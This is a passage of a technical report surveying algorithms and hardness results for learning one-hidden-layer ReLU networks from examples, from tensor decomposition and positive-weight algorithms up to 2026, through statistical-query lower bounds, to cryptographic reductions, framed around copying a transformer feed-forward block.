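*Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs* (2018) allows any input distribution in which x and −x are equally likely, not only Gaussians. For one ReLU neuron with weights w, we can write ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. In the average of y·x, the |t|/2 terms for x and −x cancel, which leaves half the covariance matrix of the inputs times w. The observer can estimate that matrix and invert it to recover w. Bakshi and colleagues use results from this work to extend their exact recovery to symmetric inputs. Activations inside a language model need not be symmetric, even after the observer subtracts their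 mean.

### The cost for a transformer layer

The feed-forward block described earlier, with 4,096 inputs and outputs and 11,008 hidden units, violates these assumptions. It has more units than inputs, so the hidden weight vectors are linearly dependent, and more units than outputs, so the output matrix cannot have rank k. Its units are also gated, and a gated unit SiLU(u·x)·(v·x) with perpendicular u and v adds a multiple of uvᵀ + vuᵀ to M₂, rather than a multiple of wwᵀ for a single vector w.

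Even if the units were plain ReLUs, the observer would have to use ℓ = 2. C(4,097, 2) is about 8.4 million, far more than the 11,008 units, and with vector outputs a fourth-order tensor is enough. That tensor has 4,096⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries for each output coordinate. Storing them at two bytes each takes about 560 terabytes, or 23 if the observer stores only the distinct ones. Awasthi and colleagues' bound on the number of examples also grows as d⁴. At a million examples a second, collecting 2.8 × 10¹⁴ would take nine years.

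Contracting with a probe avoids storing the full tensor, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can't separate 11,008 neurons at once. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead contract tensors of much higher order, which they compute implicitly, to pick out a few directions at a time. When the output weights are positive, their method needs no condition on the weight vectors.

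## Learning sums of ReLUs with arbitrary weights

Tensor decomposition can fail when weight vectors are nearly parallel or linearly dependent, but a learner may still be able to predict the outputs without recovering the weights. Take the nearly parallel pair from the last section, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.995, 0.1), with both output weights equal to 1. A single neuron with weight vector w₁ + w₂ computes almost the same function. It differs from the pair only on inputs where one neuron is active and the other is not. Its average squared error is about 0.00005, compared with an average squared label of about 2. This error shrinks with the cube of the angle between the two weight vectors, so neurons that are harder to tell apart can be merged with less error.

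Merging fails when the output weights have opposite signs. The function 10·ReLU(w₁·x) − 10·ReLU(w₂·x) is close to −x₂ when x₁ is positive and close to zero otherwise. Its average square is about 0.5, and no single neuron reproduces it. The known algorithms for positive output weights are therefore much faster than those that allow either sign.

### Positive output weights from 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns sums of ReLUs with positive output weights in polynomial time for any fixed width, with no condition on the hidden weight vectors. The problem had been open even for three neurons. As in the last section, the neurons have no biases and the inputs are Gaussian.

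Like the method of Zhong and colleagues, the algorithm first projects the inputs onto the space spanned by the k leading eigenvectors of the moment matrix M₂. With positive output weights, this works even if the weight vectors are linearly dependent. For weight vectors of length 1 and any direction v,

vᵀM₂v = 0.399 · (a₁(w₁·v)² + … + a_k(w_k·v)²).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if v is perpendicular to every hidden weight vector. The projection therefore nearly preserves every weight vector with a substantial output weight, and it reduces the number of inputs from d to k.

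M₂ does not determine the weights within that space, so the learner tries a fine grid of candidate networks and keeps one that fits. Each candidate has k weight vectors with k coordinates each, so the search covers k² numbers and takes at most (k/ε)^(Ck²) steps for some constant C. The learner needs far fewer examples than steps, roughly d times a polynomial in k/ε. The running time is polynomial in d only while k is below about √(log d), which is around 4 when d is a million.

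*Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, December 2020) replaced the grid with a much shorter list of candidates. For example, suppose the hidden weight vectors are the three coordinate directions in three dimensions. The polynomials x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are all zero at these vectors, and the only other unit vectors where all three are zero are their negatives. A learner with these polynomials therefore has six candidates instead of a whole sphere.

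The learner can find such polynomials from the data. It can use the moments of degree 2m to compute a₁p(w₁)² + … + a_kp(w_k)² for any polynomial p whose terms all have degree m. Again no term in this sum is negative, so a small total means that p nearly vanishes at every weight vector wᵢ whose coefficient aᵢ is not too small. Many such polynomials exist, because each weight vector imposes only one condition on p.

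Diakonikolas and Kane prove that about (k/ε)^O(m²k^(1/m)) small balls cover all the points where these polynomials nearly vanish. Setting m to about log k makes k^(1/m) a constant, which gives a running time of (k/ε)^O(log² k). This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of k but far more slowly than an exponential. With 10 neurons, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1 in the exponents, the number of steps falls from 10²⁰⁰ to about 40 billion. The network that the algorithm outputs is a positive sum of ReLUs, but it has quasi-polynomially many neurons.

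### Working with tensors too large to write down

Both of these algorithms search through candidates. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) gives an algorithm that avoids this search by estimating the target's Hermite expansion directly. This requires high-order moment tensors, and one of order 20 with d = 1,000 has 10⁶⁰ entries.

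The method relies on the low rank of these tensors. Apart from a known constant, the moment tensor of order 2t is the sum of the terms aᵢwᵢ^⊗2t. Arranged as a dᵗ × dᵗ matrix, it has rank at most k, and its columns span a space that contains every wᵢ^⊗t. Once the learner has this space, each wᵢ^⊗(t+1) lies in a known space of kd dimensions, formed by combining the k dimensions already found with the d dimensions of one more copy of wᵢ. The learner can therefore use a kd × kd matrix for the next step. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, that matrix has 100 million entries at every step, however high the order. The learner stores each space as a chain of small matrices and never writes out a full tensor.

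The running time is polynomial in d and k, but it contains a factor of 2^O(n), where n is the highest degree in the expansion. The theorem requires n to be large enough that the parts of a ReLU above degree n have a total variance below ε²/4. Calculating from the ReLU's Hermite coefficients gives n = 8 for ε = 0.1 but about 140 for ε = 0.01, and 2¹⁴⁰ is about 10⁴². In general, the factor is 2 raised to a polynomial in 1/ε. The method removes the quasi-polynomial dependence on width but is slower than the 2020 algorithm when the copy has to be very accurate.

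### The fully polynomial algorithm of October 2026

Diakonikolas and colleagues published an algorithm in October 2026 whose running time and number of examples are polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. It answers a question that had been open for years.

| Date | Running time for positive output weights | Student |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) | positive sum of k ReLUs |
| December 2020 | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k) | positive sum of quasi-polynomially many ReLUs |
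| 2024 | poly(d, k) · 2^poly(1/ε) | polynomial, stored in compressed form |
| October 2026 | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | linear function plus at most 2k ReLUs |

The new algorithm uses high-order tensors only to find rough directions for the hidden weights, whereas the 2024 method uses them to predict labels. A degree of about log(k/ε) is enough to find these directions, and a factor exponential in that degree, 2^O(log(k/ε)), is a power of k/ε.

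The learner first rescales the labels so that every output weight is at most 1. It can do this without knowing the target's scale, because the average label is the sum of the output weights divided by √(2π). It then uses the average of y·x to subtract the linear part of the target from the labels, which leaves

½ (a₁|w₁·x| + … + a_k|w_k·x|).

This expression is the same for wᵢ and −wᵢ, so the learner only needs to find each direction up to sign. Here, ε is the permitted average squared error. The learner can ignore every neuron whose output weight is below √ε/(4k), because together these neurons contribute less than ε to the squared error.

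**Finding rough directions.** The learner picks a random probe u and contracts the moment tensor of order 2p + 2 with it 2p times. Apart from a constant, the result is the matrix

a₁|w₁·u|²ᵖ w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_k|w_k·u|²ᵖ w_kw_kᵀ.

The high power turns a slightly larger overlap with one neuron into a much larger coefficient. Suppose two neurons have equal output weights, and u has an overlap of 0.30 with w₁ and 0.25 with w₂. For p = 1, the coefficient of w₁w₁ᵀ is 1.44 times that of w₂w₂ᵀ. For p = 20, it is about 1,470 times as large, and the leading eigenvector is almost exactly w₁. A third neuron very close to w₁ would also have a large coefficient, but it would barely change the eigenvector's direction, so the algorithm needs no minimum angle between neurons.

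A random probe favours any given neuron with probability at least one over a polynomial. Polynomially many probes therefore produce a list in which every neuron that matters has a candidate within about 8° of it, up to sign. The list also contains useless candidates, which the learner can't yet identify.

**Controlling the error with complex probes.** High powers also make the signal tiny. In 100 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.1, and raising it to the power 40 gives 10⁻⁴⁰. With real probes and direct averaging, the learner would need quasi-polynomially many examples to measure a signal this small. The 2026 algorithm instead computes the contraction implicitly, using techniques like those of 2024, and uses probes with complex coordinates.

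Diakonikolas and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a fourth-order tensor whose estimation error is a small multiple of I ⊗ I, the product of two identity matrices. Contracting the tensor twice with a probe u multiplies the error by u₁² + … + u_d². If the probe is real Gaussian, the squares are positive and add up to about d, but if it is complex Gaussian, they have random phases and mostly cancel. With d = 1,000 and probes of the same average squared length, switching from real to complex probes reduces the average squared size of the sum from 1,002,000 to 2,000. The advantage persists for higher-order tensors.

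**Refining a direction.** A candidate v within a few degrees of w₁ is not accurate enough, so the learner has to find out which way to turn it. To do this, it keeps each example with probability

exp(−(1/γ² − 1)(v·x)²/2),

where γ is a small number. This procedure, called rejection sampling, keeps a fraction γ of the examples, mostly those with v·x close to zero. Stretching the kept inputs by 1/γ along v makes them standard Gaussian again. In the new coordinates the labels still come from a positive sum of k ReLUs, but the part of each weight vector along v has shrunk by a factor of γ.

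For example, let v = (1, 0), w₁ = (0.995, 0.1) and γ = 0.01. The transformed weight vector is (0.00995, 0.1), which makes an angle of 84° with v instead of 5.7°, so it points almost entirely in the direction v has to move. The learner can find this direction by running the rough search again on the transformed examples. If v was within an angle r of w₁, a step of 0.8r in the right direction brings it within 0.6r. The search returns a new list of directions without identifying the right one, so the learner tries all of them, forwards and backwards.

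Trying every direction creates many bad candidates, so the learner tests each one and prunes those that fail. To test a candidate v, it averages y times a high-degree Hermite polynomial of v·x and divides by ReLU's Hermite coefficient of the same degree. For an even degree p, the result estimates a₁|v·w₁|ᵖ + … + a_k|v·w_k|ᵖ. If p is large enough, this sum is much larger when some important neuron lies within the required angle of v than when every neuron lies noticeably farther away. The test needs positive output weights because terms of opposite sign could cancel.

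Each candidate that passes is close to some neuron, but many may be close to the same one. The learner goes through them in turn and drops any that are too close to one already kept. At most k remain, so the list does not grow from round to round. Each round of refining, testing and pruning reduces the guaranteed angle to about 65% of its previous value. For 10 neurons and ε = 0.01, the paper's constants give 15 rounds.

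Finally, the learner fits a non-negative coefficient for each |v·x| by minimising the squared error on the examples, which is a convex problem. The algorithm also works when the labels have independent, mean-zero noise.

The theorem does not provide a practical method. Its bound on the number of examples for the testing step alone is roughly (4k²/√ε)⁸¹⁰. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and a more careful analysis could presumably reduce this exponent greatly. There was no comparable earlier theorem for positive sums of ReLUs with arbitrary directions.

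### Noisy labels and imperfect targets

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), also published in October, gives a fully polynomial algorithm for the same problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that Zheng's paper shares core techniques, terminology and some constants with their work, which they say they developed over more than two years.

Zheng's rough search contracts the tensor with a different random vector at each index. The distribution of each vector depends on the result of the previous contractions, so the remaining tensor gradually concentrates on one neuron or a group of nearly parallel ones. The refinement uses the same kind of rejection sampling. The student is also a positive sum of ReLUs, with at most k + min(k, d) neurons.

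The noise may depend on the input, provided that it averages to zero for every input and its overall variance is at most σ². The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to 1 + σ². Rounding error depends on the input but does not quite meet the zero-average condition, because the same input always produces the same error.

A second theorem allows arbitrary labels with a bounded average square. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, V the variance of the labels around g, and A the smallest average squared distance between g and any positive sum of k ReLUs whose output weights add up to at most 1. The student has at most a constant times k·log(2/ε) neurons, and its average squared error on new labels is at most

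V + C · k³ · log^(9/2)(2k/ε) · A + ε,

where C is a constant. The first term is unavoidable for any student. The factor in front of A is large, about 9 million times C for k = 10 and ε = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the target is extremely close to a positive sum of ReLUs.

A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is always convex, so its slope never decreases along any straight line through the input space. It can't rise and then level off, or form a bump. The outputs of a trained feed-forward block in a language model normally combine hidden units with weights of both signs, so neither October theorem covers them.

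### Output weights of either sign

With both signs, the first step of the 2020 algorithm can already fail. Consider the target

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

The matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ of the first two neurons add up to the identity on the plane, and so do those of the last two. The two sums cancel, so M₂ is zero. The average of y·x still gives one direction in the plane, but the learner needs fourth-order moments to find the other. With more neurons, moments of higher orders can also fail to reveal the target's directions.

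In 2023, Sitan Chen, Zehao Dou, Surbhi Goel, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka gave the first algorithm for signed sums that runs in polynomial time for every fixed width without any condition on the hidden weights. It contracts higher-order moment tensors with random vectors and finds neurons over several stages. It treats neurons that are close enough together as one, so they don't have to be well separated. Its running time is d/ε raised to a quasi-polynomial function of k. Sitan Chen and Shyam Narayanan then lowered the running time to (dk/ε)^O(k²) with a simpler, single-stage version.

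Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane reduced it further, to (dk/ε)^O(k). Their algorithm looks for a subspace outside which all moments up to an order proportional to k are small. For a direction v, let tᵢ = (wᵢ·v)² and

s_m = a₁t₁ᵐ + … + a_kt_kᵐ.

Apart from a constant, s_m is the moment of degree 2m along v. In the example above with v = (1, 0), the values of tᵢ are 1, 0, ½ and ½, so s₁ = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 but s₂ = 1 − ¼ − ¼ = ½. The cancellation cannot continue forever. For two neurons,

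s_(m+2) = (t₁ + t₂) · s_(m+1) − t₁t₂ · s_m,

so if s₁ and s₂ are both zero, every later s_m is zero as well. For k neurons, the same holds once the first k values are zero. Measured moments are only approximately zero, so the proof also has to limit how much small errors grow from one order to the next. It does this with Schur polynomials, a family of symmetric polynomials from algebra.

Moments of order proportional to k are therefore enough, but the number of examples needed to estimate them grows as d^O(k). With d = 1,000, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, (dk/ε)ᵏ is 10⁵⁰. Methods that use only averages of the label times a function of the input can't avoid an exponent proportional to k. The October 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues can work from such averages alone, so a small modification can't extend it to signed weights.

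Other kinds of algorithm might still be faster. Diakonikolas and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for signed sums without biases, and no solution seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Diakonikolas and Kane wrote in 2024 that cryptographic hardness rules out a running time polynomial in d and k for signed weights, but the theorem they cite, by Li and colleagues, is about networks that also have biases and are learned from noisy labels.

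### What changes when the observer chooses the inputs

All these bounds are for random examples. Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved in 2021 that if the observer can choose the inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn these sums even with signed weights and biases. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, its number of queries and running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and a bound on the size of the weights and biases.

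Chosen inputs help because a ReLU network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off. Consider the target from the beginning of the report,

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and move along the line x = (t, 0). The function has one kink at t = 0, where the first neuron switches on, and another at t = 1, where the second does. Away from the kinks, d + 1 queries at nearby points give the exact gradient. It is (0, 0) before the first kink, (2, −2) between the two, and (1, −3) after the second.

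The gradient jumps by a₁w₁ = (2, −2) at the first kink and by a₂w₂ = (−1, −1) at the second. The positions of the kinks give the biases. The observer cannot tell from a jump whether a neuron has switched on or off, but the two possibilities differ only by a linear function, which a few more queries determine. The observer can locate a kink by repeatedly halving an interval whose two ends have different gradients. Twenty halvings reduce an interval of length 1 to about a millionth. Groups of nearly identical neurons are the difficult case because their kinks almost coincide.

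Algorithms that learn from random examples can't compare nearby points this way, so they rely on averages over the whole sample. Every neuron contributes to these averages, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

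## Why gradient-like methods fail on some wide networks

In June 2020, two groups independently built networks whose neurons cancel each other so thoroughly that gradient descent on squared error fails to learn them. Every other method that uses only averages of the label times a function of the input also fails. Once the width grows with the input dimension d, these methods need resources that grow faster than any fixed power of d. The proofs require no cryptographic assumption.

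### Statistical queries

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns from approximate averages, without seeing individual examples. It chooses a bounded function φ(x, y) and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average E[φ(x, y)]. It can use each answer to choose the next query. With real data, one can answer a query by averaging φ over about 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) treats this conversion as a heuristic. A lower bound in this model allows for the worst possible error within τ, whereas sampling error is random.

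A correlational statistical query (CSQ) has the form E[y·q(x)], so the label enters only as a factor. Gradient descent on squared error needs nothing else from the labels. If the student computes h(x), the gradient of its average squared error with respect to its weights is

2E[h(x)·∇h(x)] − 2E[y·∇h(x)].

The first term contains no labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it. The second term is a list of correlational queries, one for each weight of the student. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) that this is true for any student architecture, and that logistic loss, the usual loss for yes/no labels, also needs only correlational queries.

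The moment tensors of the earlier sections are also averages of y times a function of x, so tensor decomposition is correlational. Methods that square the labels or keep only the examples with large labels are not correlational. Neither is minimising the absolute error |h(x) − y|, because its gradient contains the sign of h(x) − y. All three methods use only averages, so they are still SQ algorithms. Lattice algorithms are not SQ algorithms, because they exploit exact arithmetic relations in the data.

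### Eight neurons that cancel

Diakonikolas and colleagues built their hard target in a plane, in the same 2020 paper that gave an algorithm for positive output weights. They place 2m ReLU neurons at equal angles of 180°/m and alternate their output weights between +1 and −1. For ReLU, m has to be even. With m = 4, the eight weight vectors are 45° apart and opposite vectors have the same sign. Since ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, the network computes

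f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This function is not zero, since it equals −0.414 at (1, 0) and +0.414 at (1/√2, 1/√2). If m were odd and greater than 1, opposite neurons would have opposite signs, each pair would reduce to a linear function, and the sum would be zero.

With Gaussian inputs, f is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4. Odd-degree terms average to zero because f(x) = f(−x). For the even-degree terms, let p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then p and q are also independent standard Gaussians, and f = |x₁| + |x₂| − |p| − |q|. All four absolute values have the same average, 0.798, so f averages to zero.

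For degree 2, the calculation also needs the average of |z|³ for a standard Gaussian z, which is 1.596.

- In the average of f·x₁², |x₁| contributes 1.596 and |x₂| contributes 0.798, for a total of 2.394. Since x₁² = (p² + q²)/2 + pq, |p| and |q| contribute (1.596 + 0.798)/2 = 1.197 each, which is also 2.394 in total. The difference is zero, and the same holds for x₂².
- In the average of f·x₁x₂, |x₁| and |x₂| contribute nothing. Since x₁x₂ = (p² − q²)/2, |p| contributes 0.399 and |q| contributes −0.399, so they cancel.

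The first polynomials to correlate with f have degree 4, for example x₁⁴ − 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴.

The general proof rotates the plane by 180°/m, which moves each neuron onto the next one. That neuron has the opposite sign, so f becomes −f. On any circle around the origin, f therefore contains only waves with an odd multiple of m cycles (m, 3m, 5m and so on), while a polynomial of degree below m contains only waves with fewer than m cycles. The product of two waves with different numbers of cycles averages to zero over the circle, so the product of f and the polynomial does too.

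### Hiding the plane

Diakonikolas and colleagues make the target hard to learn by placing this plane at an unknown position in d dimensions. They pick two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and the target is f(u·x, v·x), rescaled to have variance 1. Two random planes in high dimension are almost perpendicular, with dot products of about 1/√d between their unit vectors. Because f has no part of degree below m, the correlation between two such targets is at most about (1/√d)ᵐ. For d = 1,000, this bound is 10⁻⁶ when m = 4 and 10⁻¹⁵ when m = 10. The number of nearly perpendicular planes that fit in d dimensions is also exponential in a power of d.

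Almost every correlational query gives an answer close to zero for all these targets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this with Bessel's inequality, a generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem. If the targets are exactly uncorrelated and the query function q has an average square of at most 1, then the squares of q's correlations with all the targets add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² targets can have a correlation with q above τ, and zero is a valid answer for all the others.

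With τ = 0.001 and 10¹⁵ possible targets, an answer of zero rules out at most a million of them, so the learner needs about a billion queries. This number changes little if the targets are slightly correlated. If there are N targets and no two have a correlation above δ, the learner needs at least N(τ² − δ)/2 queries, according to *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022).

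While the answers are zero, the gradient is the same as if every label were zero. Training then pushes the student towards the zero function, whose error equals the target's full variance.

### The two theorems

Both June 2020 theorems concern regression with exact labels and standard Gaussian inputs. In the bounds below, Ω(m) means at least some constant times m.

Diakonikolas and colleagues consider targets with 2m neurons and variance 1. To bring the average squared error below a certain small constant, any correlational algorithm must either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries, which takes exponential time, or make at least one query with a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(m)). In the proof, the tolerance is the square root of the correlation between targets, or roughly d^(−m/4), which corresponds to d^(m/2) examples. Ignoring constants, for d = 1,000 this is a million examples with 8 neurons, 10¹² with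 16 and 10²⁴ with 32.

Goel and colleagues use a different family. They choose s of the d coordinates and create a neuron for each of the 2ˢ ways to give these coordinates plus or minus signs. The neuron's output weight is the product of its signs. For s = 2 and the coordinates x₁ and x₂, the network is

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

Changing the sign of x₂ changes the sign of this function but leaves the corresponding network on x₁ and x₃ unchanged, so the product of the two networks averages to zero. This argument works for any input distribution that is unchanged by flipping the signs of coordinates, but the proof that the networks are not close to zero needs Gaussian inputs. With d = 1,000 and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such networks, each with 1,024 neurons.

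They prove that for width k = 2ˢ, a correlational learner needs d^Ω(log k) queries, even if each query has a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log k)). The required error is smaller than a constant because the targets' size shrinks like a power of 1/k. If the width is a power of d, the learner needs d^Ω(log d) queries, which is superpolynomial.

The exponent grows with log k in one theorem and with k in the other. For 1,024 neurons, the first exponent is proportional to 10 and the second to 1,024. Both bounds are polynomial in d for a fixed width, but they exceed every polynomial if the width grows with d, however slowly.

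Known algorithms nearly match the stronger bound. In *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, Chen and Narayanan (2023) note that their method for signed sums is correlational. A refinement reduces the method's exponent from a multiple of k² to a multiple of k on the alternating-sign network, and Diakonikolas and Kane later achieved the same reduction for every signed sum. Correlational queries are enough for a fully polynomial algorithm when the output weights are positive, so the difficulty for correlational methods comes from the signs of those weights.

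### Squaring the labels finds the plane

The obvious objection is that the correlational model is too weak, and the hard example itself supports it. Rotating the plane by 180°/m changes f to −f but leaves f² unchanged. For a target with variance 1, a short calculation gives

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = uuᵀ + vvᵀ.

The two leading eigenvectors of this matrix span the hidden plane. Whatever the width, a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate them. Independent noise in the labels does not change the average. After estimating the plane, the learner only has to fit a function of two variables. With 32 neurons and d = 1,000, squaring the labels avoids needing roughly 10²⁴ examples.

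The idea extends far beyond this example. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models*, study ReLU networks of any depth without biases. If such a network depends on K directions of the input, has slope at most L and has variance 1, their algorithm learns it to squared error ε from

d² · 2^O(K³L²/ε²)

examples. It groups examples whose labels fall in the same narrow range and looks for directions in which the inputs of a group do not look Gaussian. It then repeats the search, also grouping by the directions already found. The alternating-sign network has K = 2 at every width, so the power of d stays at 2. The other factor still grows, because L increases with the width when the variance is fixed at 1.

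They also prove a lower bound for all statistical query (SQ) algorithms. Roughly, a target is hard if the learner can reach a stage where it has found some directions but not enough to predict the label, and the remaining directions give no low-degree signal even after grouping examples by label. ReLU networks without biases always give a degree-2 signal, so this bound does not show that they are hard to learn.

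### Why there is no general bound for these networks

Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes found an obstacle to extending the 2020 theorems from correlational queries to all statistical queries. The obstacle, which Chen and colleagues describe, applies to families of noise-free, real-valued functions in which any two functions agree with probability zero.

Suppose the learner has a finite list of such functions, one of which is the target. It splits the list in half and asks how often the label equals the output of some function in the first half. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 if not. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, a thousand of these queries identify the target, even with a tolerance of 0.4. Evaluating such a query on real data would take impractically long, but only the number of queries and their tolerance matter in the SQ model. Chen and colleagues call this a "cheating" algorithm.

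Alternating-sign networks on planes that meet only at the origin satisfy the condition because each is piecewise linear with a nonzero slope that lies in its own plane, so any two agree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. So no general SQ bound can hold for a finite list of these networks with exact labels. Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using networks with two hidden layers that agree on a substantial share of inputs.

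Ordinary training can also fall outside the correlational model when it reuses examples. Dandi and colleagues conclude that the correlational bounds apply only to one-pass training, not to gradient methods in general. But reusing a batch for a few steps may not help here, because the alternating-sign network is an even function, and this kind of reuse already fails on single neurons that are even functions.

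### Yes/no labels and arbitrary noise

Transforming the labels does not help if they are only +1 or −1. The square of such a label is always 1, and any query can be rewritten as

φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½y·[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

The first part does not involve the label, and the second is a correlational query. For yes/no labels, a learner that knows the input distribution therefore gains nothing from using general statistical queries instead of correlational ones.

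Goel, Gollakota and colleagues used this setting to prove a bound for all SQ algorithms. They pass the network's output through a function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and use the result as the average of a random ±1 label. An SQ algorithm needs d^Ω(log k) queries of tolerance d^(−Ω(log k)) to predict the label even slightly better than a coin flip, by a margin that shrinks like a power of 1/k. In *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, Goel, Gollakota and Klivans use the alternating-sign network to prove a stronger result. At a tolerance of d^(−Θ(k)), where Θ(k) means proportional to k, a learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d to estimate the average labels to within a root-mean-square error of about 1/k⁶.

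This reply to the objection matters when someone sees only a model's yes/no decisions, but it matters less for a secured block, whose outputs are vectors of many-digit numbers.

The same paper gives another general bound, for a single ReLU neuron with arbitrary labels. The learner must find a function whose correlation with the labels is within ε of the best neuron's. For some constants b and c, it needs either a tolerance finer than d^(−(1/ε)^b) or at least ε·2^(d^c) queries. The proof assumes a fast learner for this task and calls it repeatedly. Each call finds a function that matches the remaining error, and together these functions would learn the alternating-sign network from yes/no labels, which is known to be hard.

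A single neuron is easy to learn when the labels are exact or have independent noise, so this difficulty comes entirely from the arbitrary labels. Such labels are a poor model of rounding errors in a secured block, but a better model of a student that is too simple for the target, because the part of the target that the student cannot express acts like structured noise.

### Fitting by gradient descent

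The 2020 theorems imply that no choice of student architecture guarantees that training on squared error will learn every target. Adding neurons removed many of the spurious minima in Safran and Shamir's experiments, but it does not help here, because the labels contribute almost nothing to the gradient for every student. The error would stay close to the variance of the labels.

*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that shows this kind of failure. The targets were built from sigmoid neurons and applied a wave-like function to the sum of an unknown subset of the input coordinates. Student networks were trained on them with various architectures, learning rates and batch sizes. Once the steepness of the sigmoids times √d passed a threshold, the students predicted no better than a constant. The paper's theorem covers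 any loss function, but only for queries that change gradually with their inputs and have limited accuracy, so it does not rule out learning these targets by training with very large batches.

The theorems cover gradient descent with an approximate average gradient, including versions that add random noise to each step. They do not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues cite a result that stochastic gradient descent on a suitably designed network can imitate any polynomial-time learner. An unconditional proof that stochastic gradient descent fails would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is far beyond current methods.

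The theorems also concern worst-case weights, of which the alternating-sign network is an extreme case. With 32 neurons and output weights of ±1, each neuron's output has an average square of 0.5, but their sum has an average square of 0.0065. All 32 weight vectors lie in one plane, at exact angles. A small random perturbation of the hidden weights breaks this arrangement, and the tensor method of Awasthi and colleagues, which is also correlational, can then learn the network in polynomial time.

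If a student's error stays at the variance of the labels, the cause may be the loss function rather than a lack of data. The copier can test this by averaging y²(xxᵀ − I) over the examples already collected and checking whether a few eigenvalues of the resulting matrix stand out from the rest, which takes little computation.

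## Cryptographic hardness with one hidden layer

The lower bounds of the last section apply only to learners that use averages, and the alternating-sign network becomes easy to learn once the learner squares the labels. A reduction from cryptography avoids both limits. It shows how to use a fast learner as a subroutine to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can solve. The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works or what form the student takes, so it covers every polynomial-time method, including stochastic gradient descent.

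### Learning to decrypt

In a public-key cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore generate any number of training examples for the decryption function by encrypting random bits and pairing each ciphertext with its bit. A learner that predicts the bit of a new ciphertext even slightly better than a coin flip breaks the system. If the system is secure, no fast learner exists for any family of functions that contains its decryption functions.

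Klivans and Sherstov's 2009 paper *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* applied this argument to two cryptosystems designed by Oded Regev. In one, the private key s is a list of whole numbers, and a ciphertext is a list a and a single number b. The recipient computes b − a·s modulo a prime p. The encrypted bit is 0 if the result is near 0, and 1 if it is near p/2. With p = 11, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 1), a·s is 17. If b = 7, the result is −10, which equals 1 modulo 11, so the bit is 0. If b = 1, the result is −16, which equals 6 modulo 11, so the bit is 1.

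Klivans and Sherstov proved that it is hard to learn a network with one hidden layer of threshold neurons that outputs 1 only when all its neurons are active. With d inputs, d^ε neurons are enough to make learning hard, for any fixed ε > 0. Such a network can't compute the decryption function from the bits of the ciphertext alone, so the proof also uses products of pairs of bits as inputs.

The hard inputs are therefore strings of zeros and ones in which many coordinates are products of others. The proof does not carry over to Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the theorem concerns learning without assumptions about the input distribution and does not imply that practical networks are hard to learn. Without such assumptions, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even two threshold neurons, according to *Improved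 Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026).

### Equations without their whole-number part

Breaking the cryptosystem above amounts to solving noisy linear equations modulo p, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version with Gaussian inputs, CLWE. The labels are

z = γ(w·x) + ξ mod 1,

where w is a hidden vector of length 1, γ is a number called the frequency, ξ is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains.

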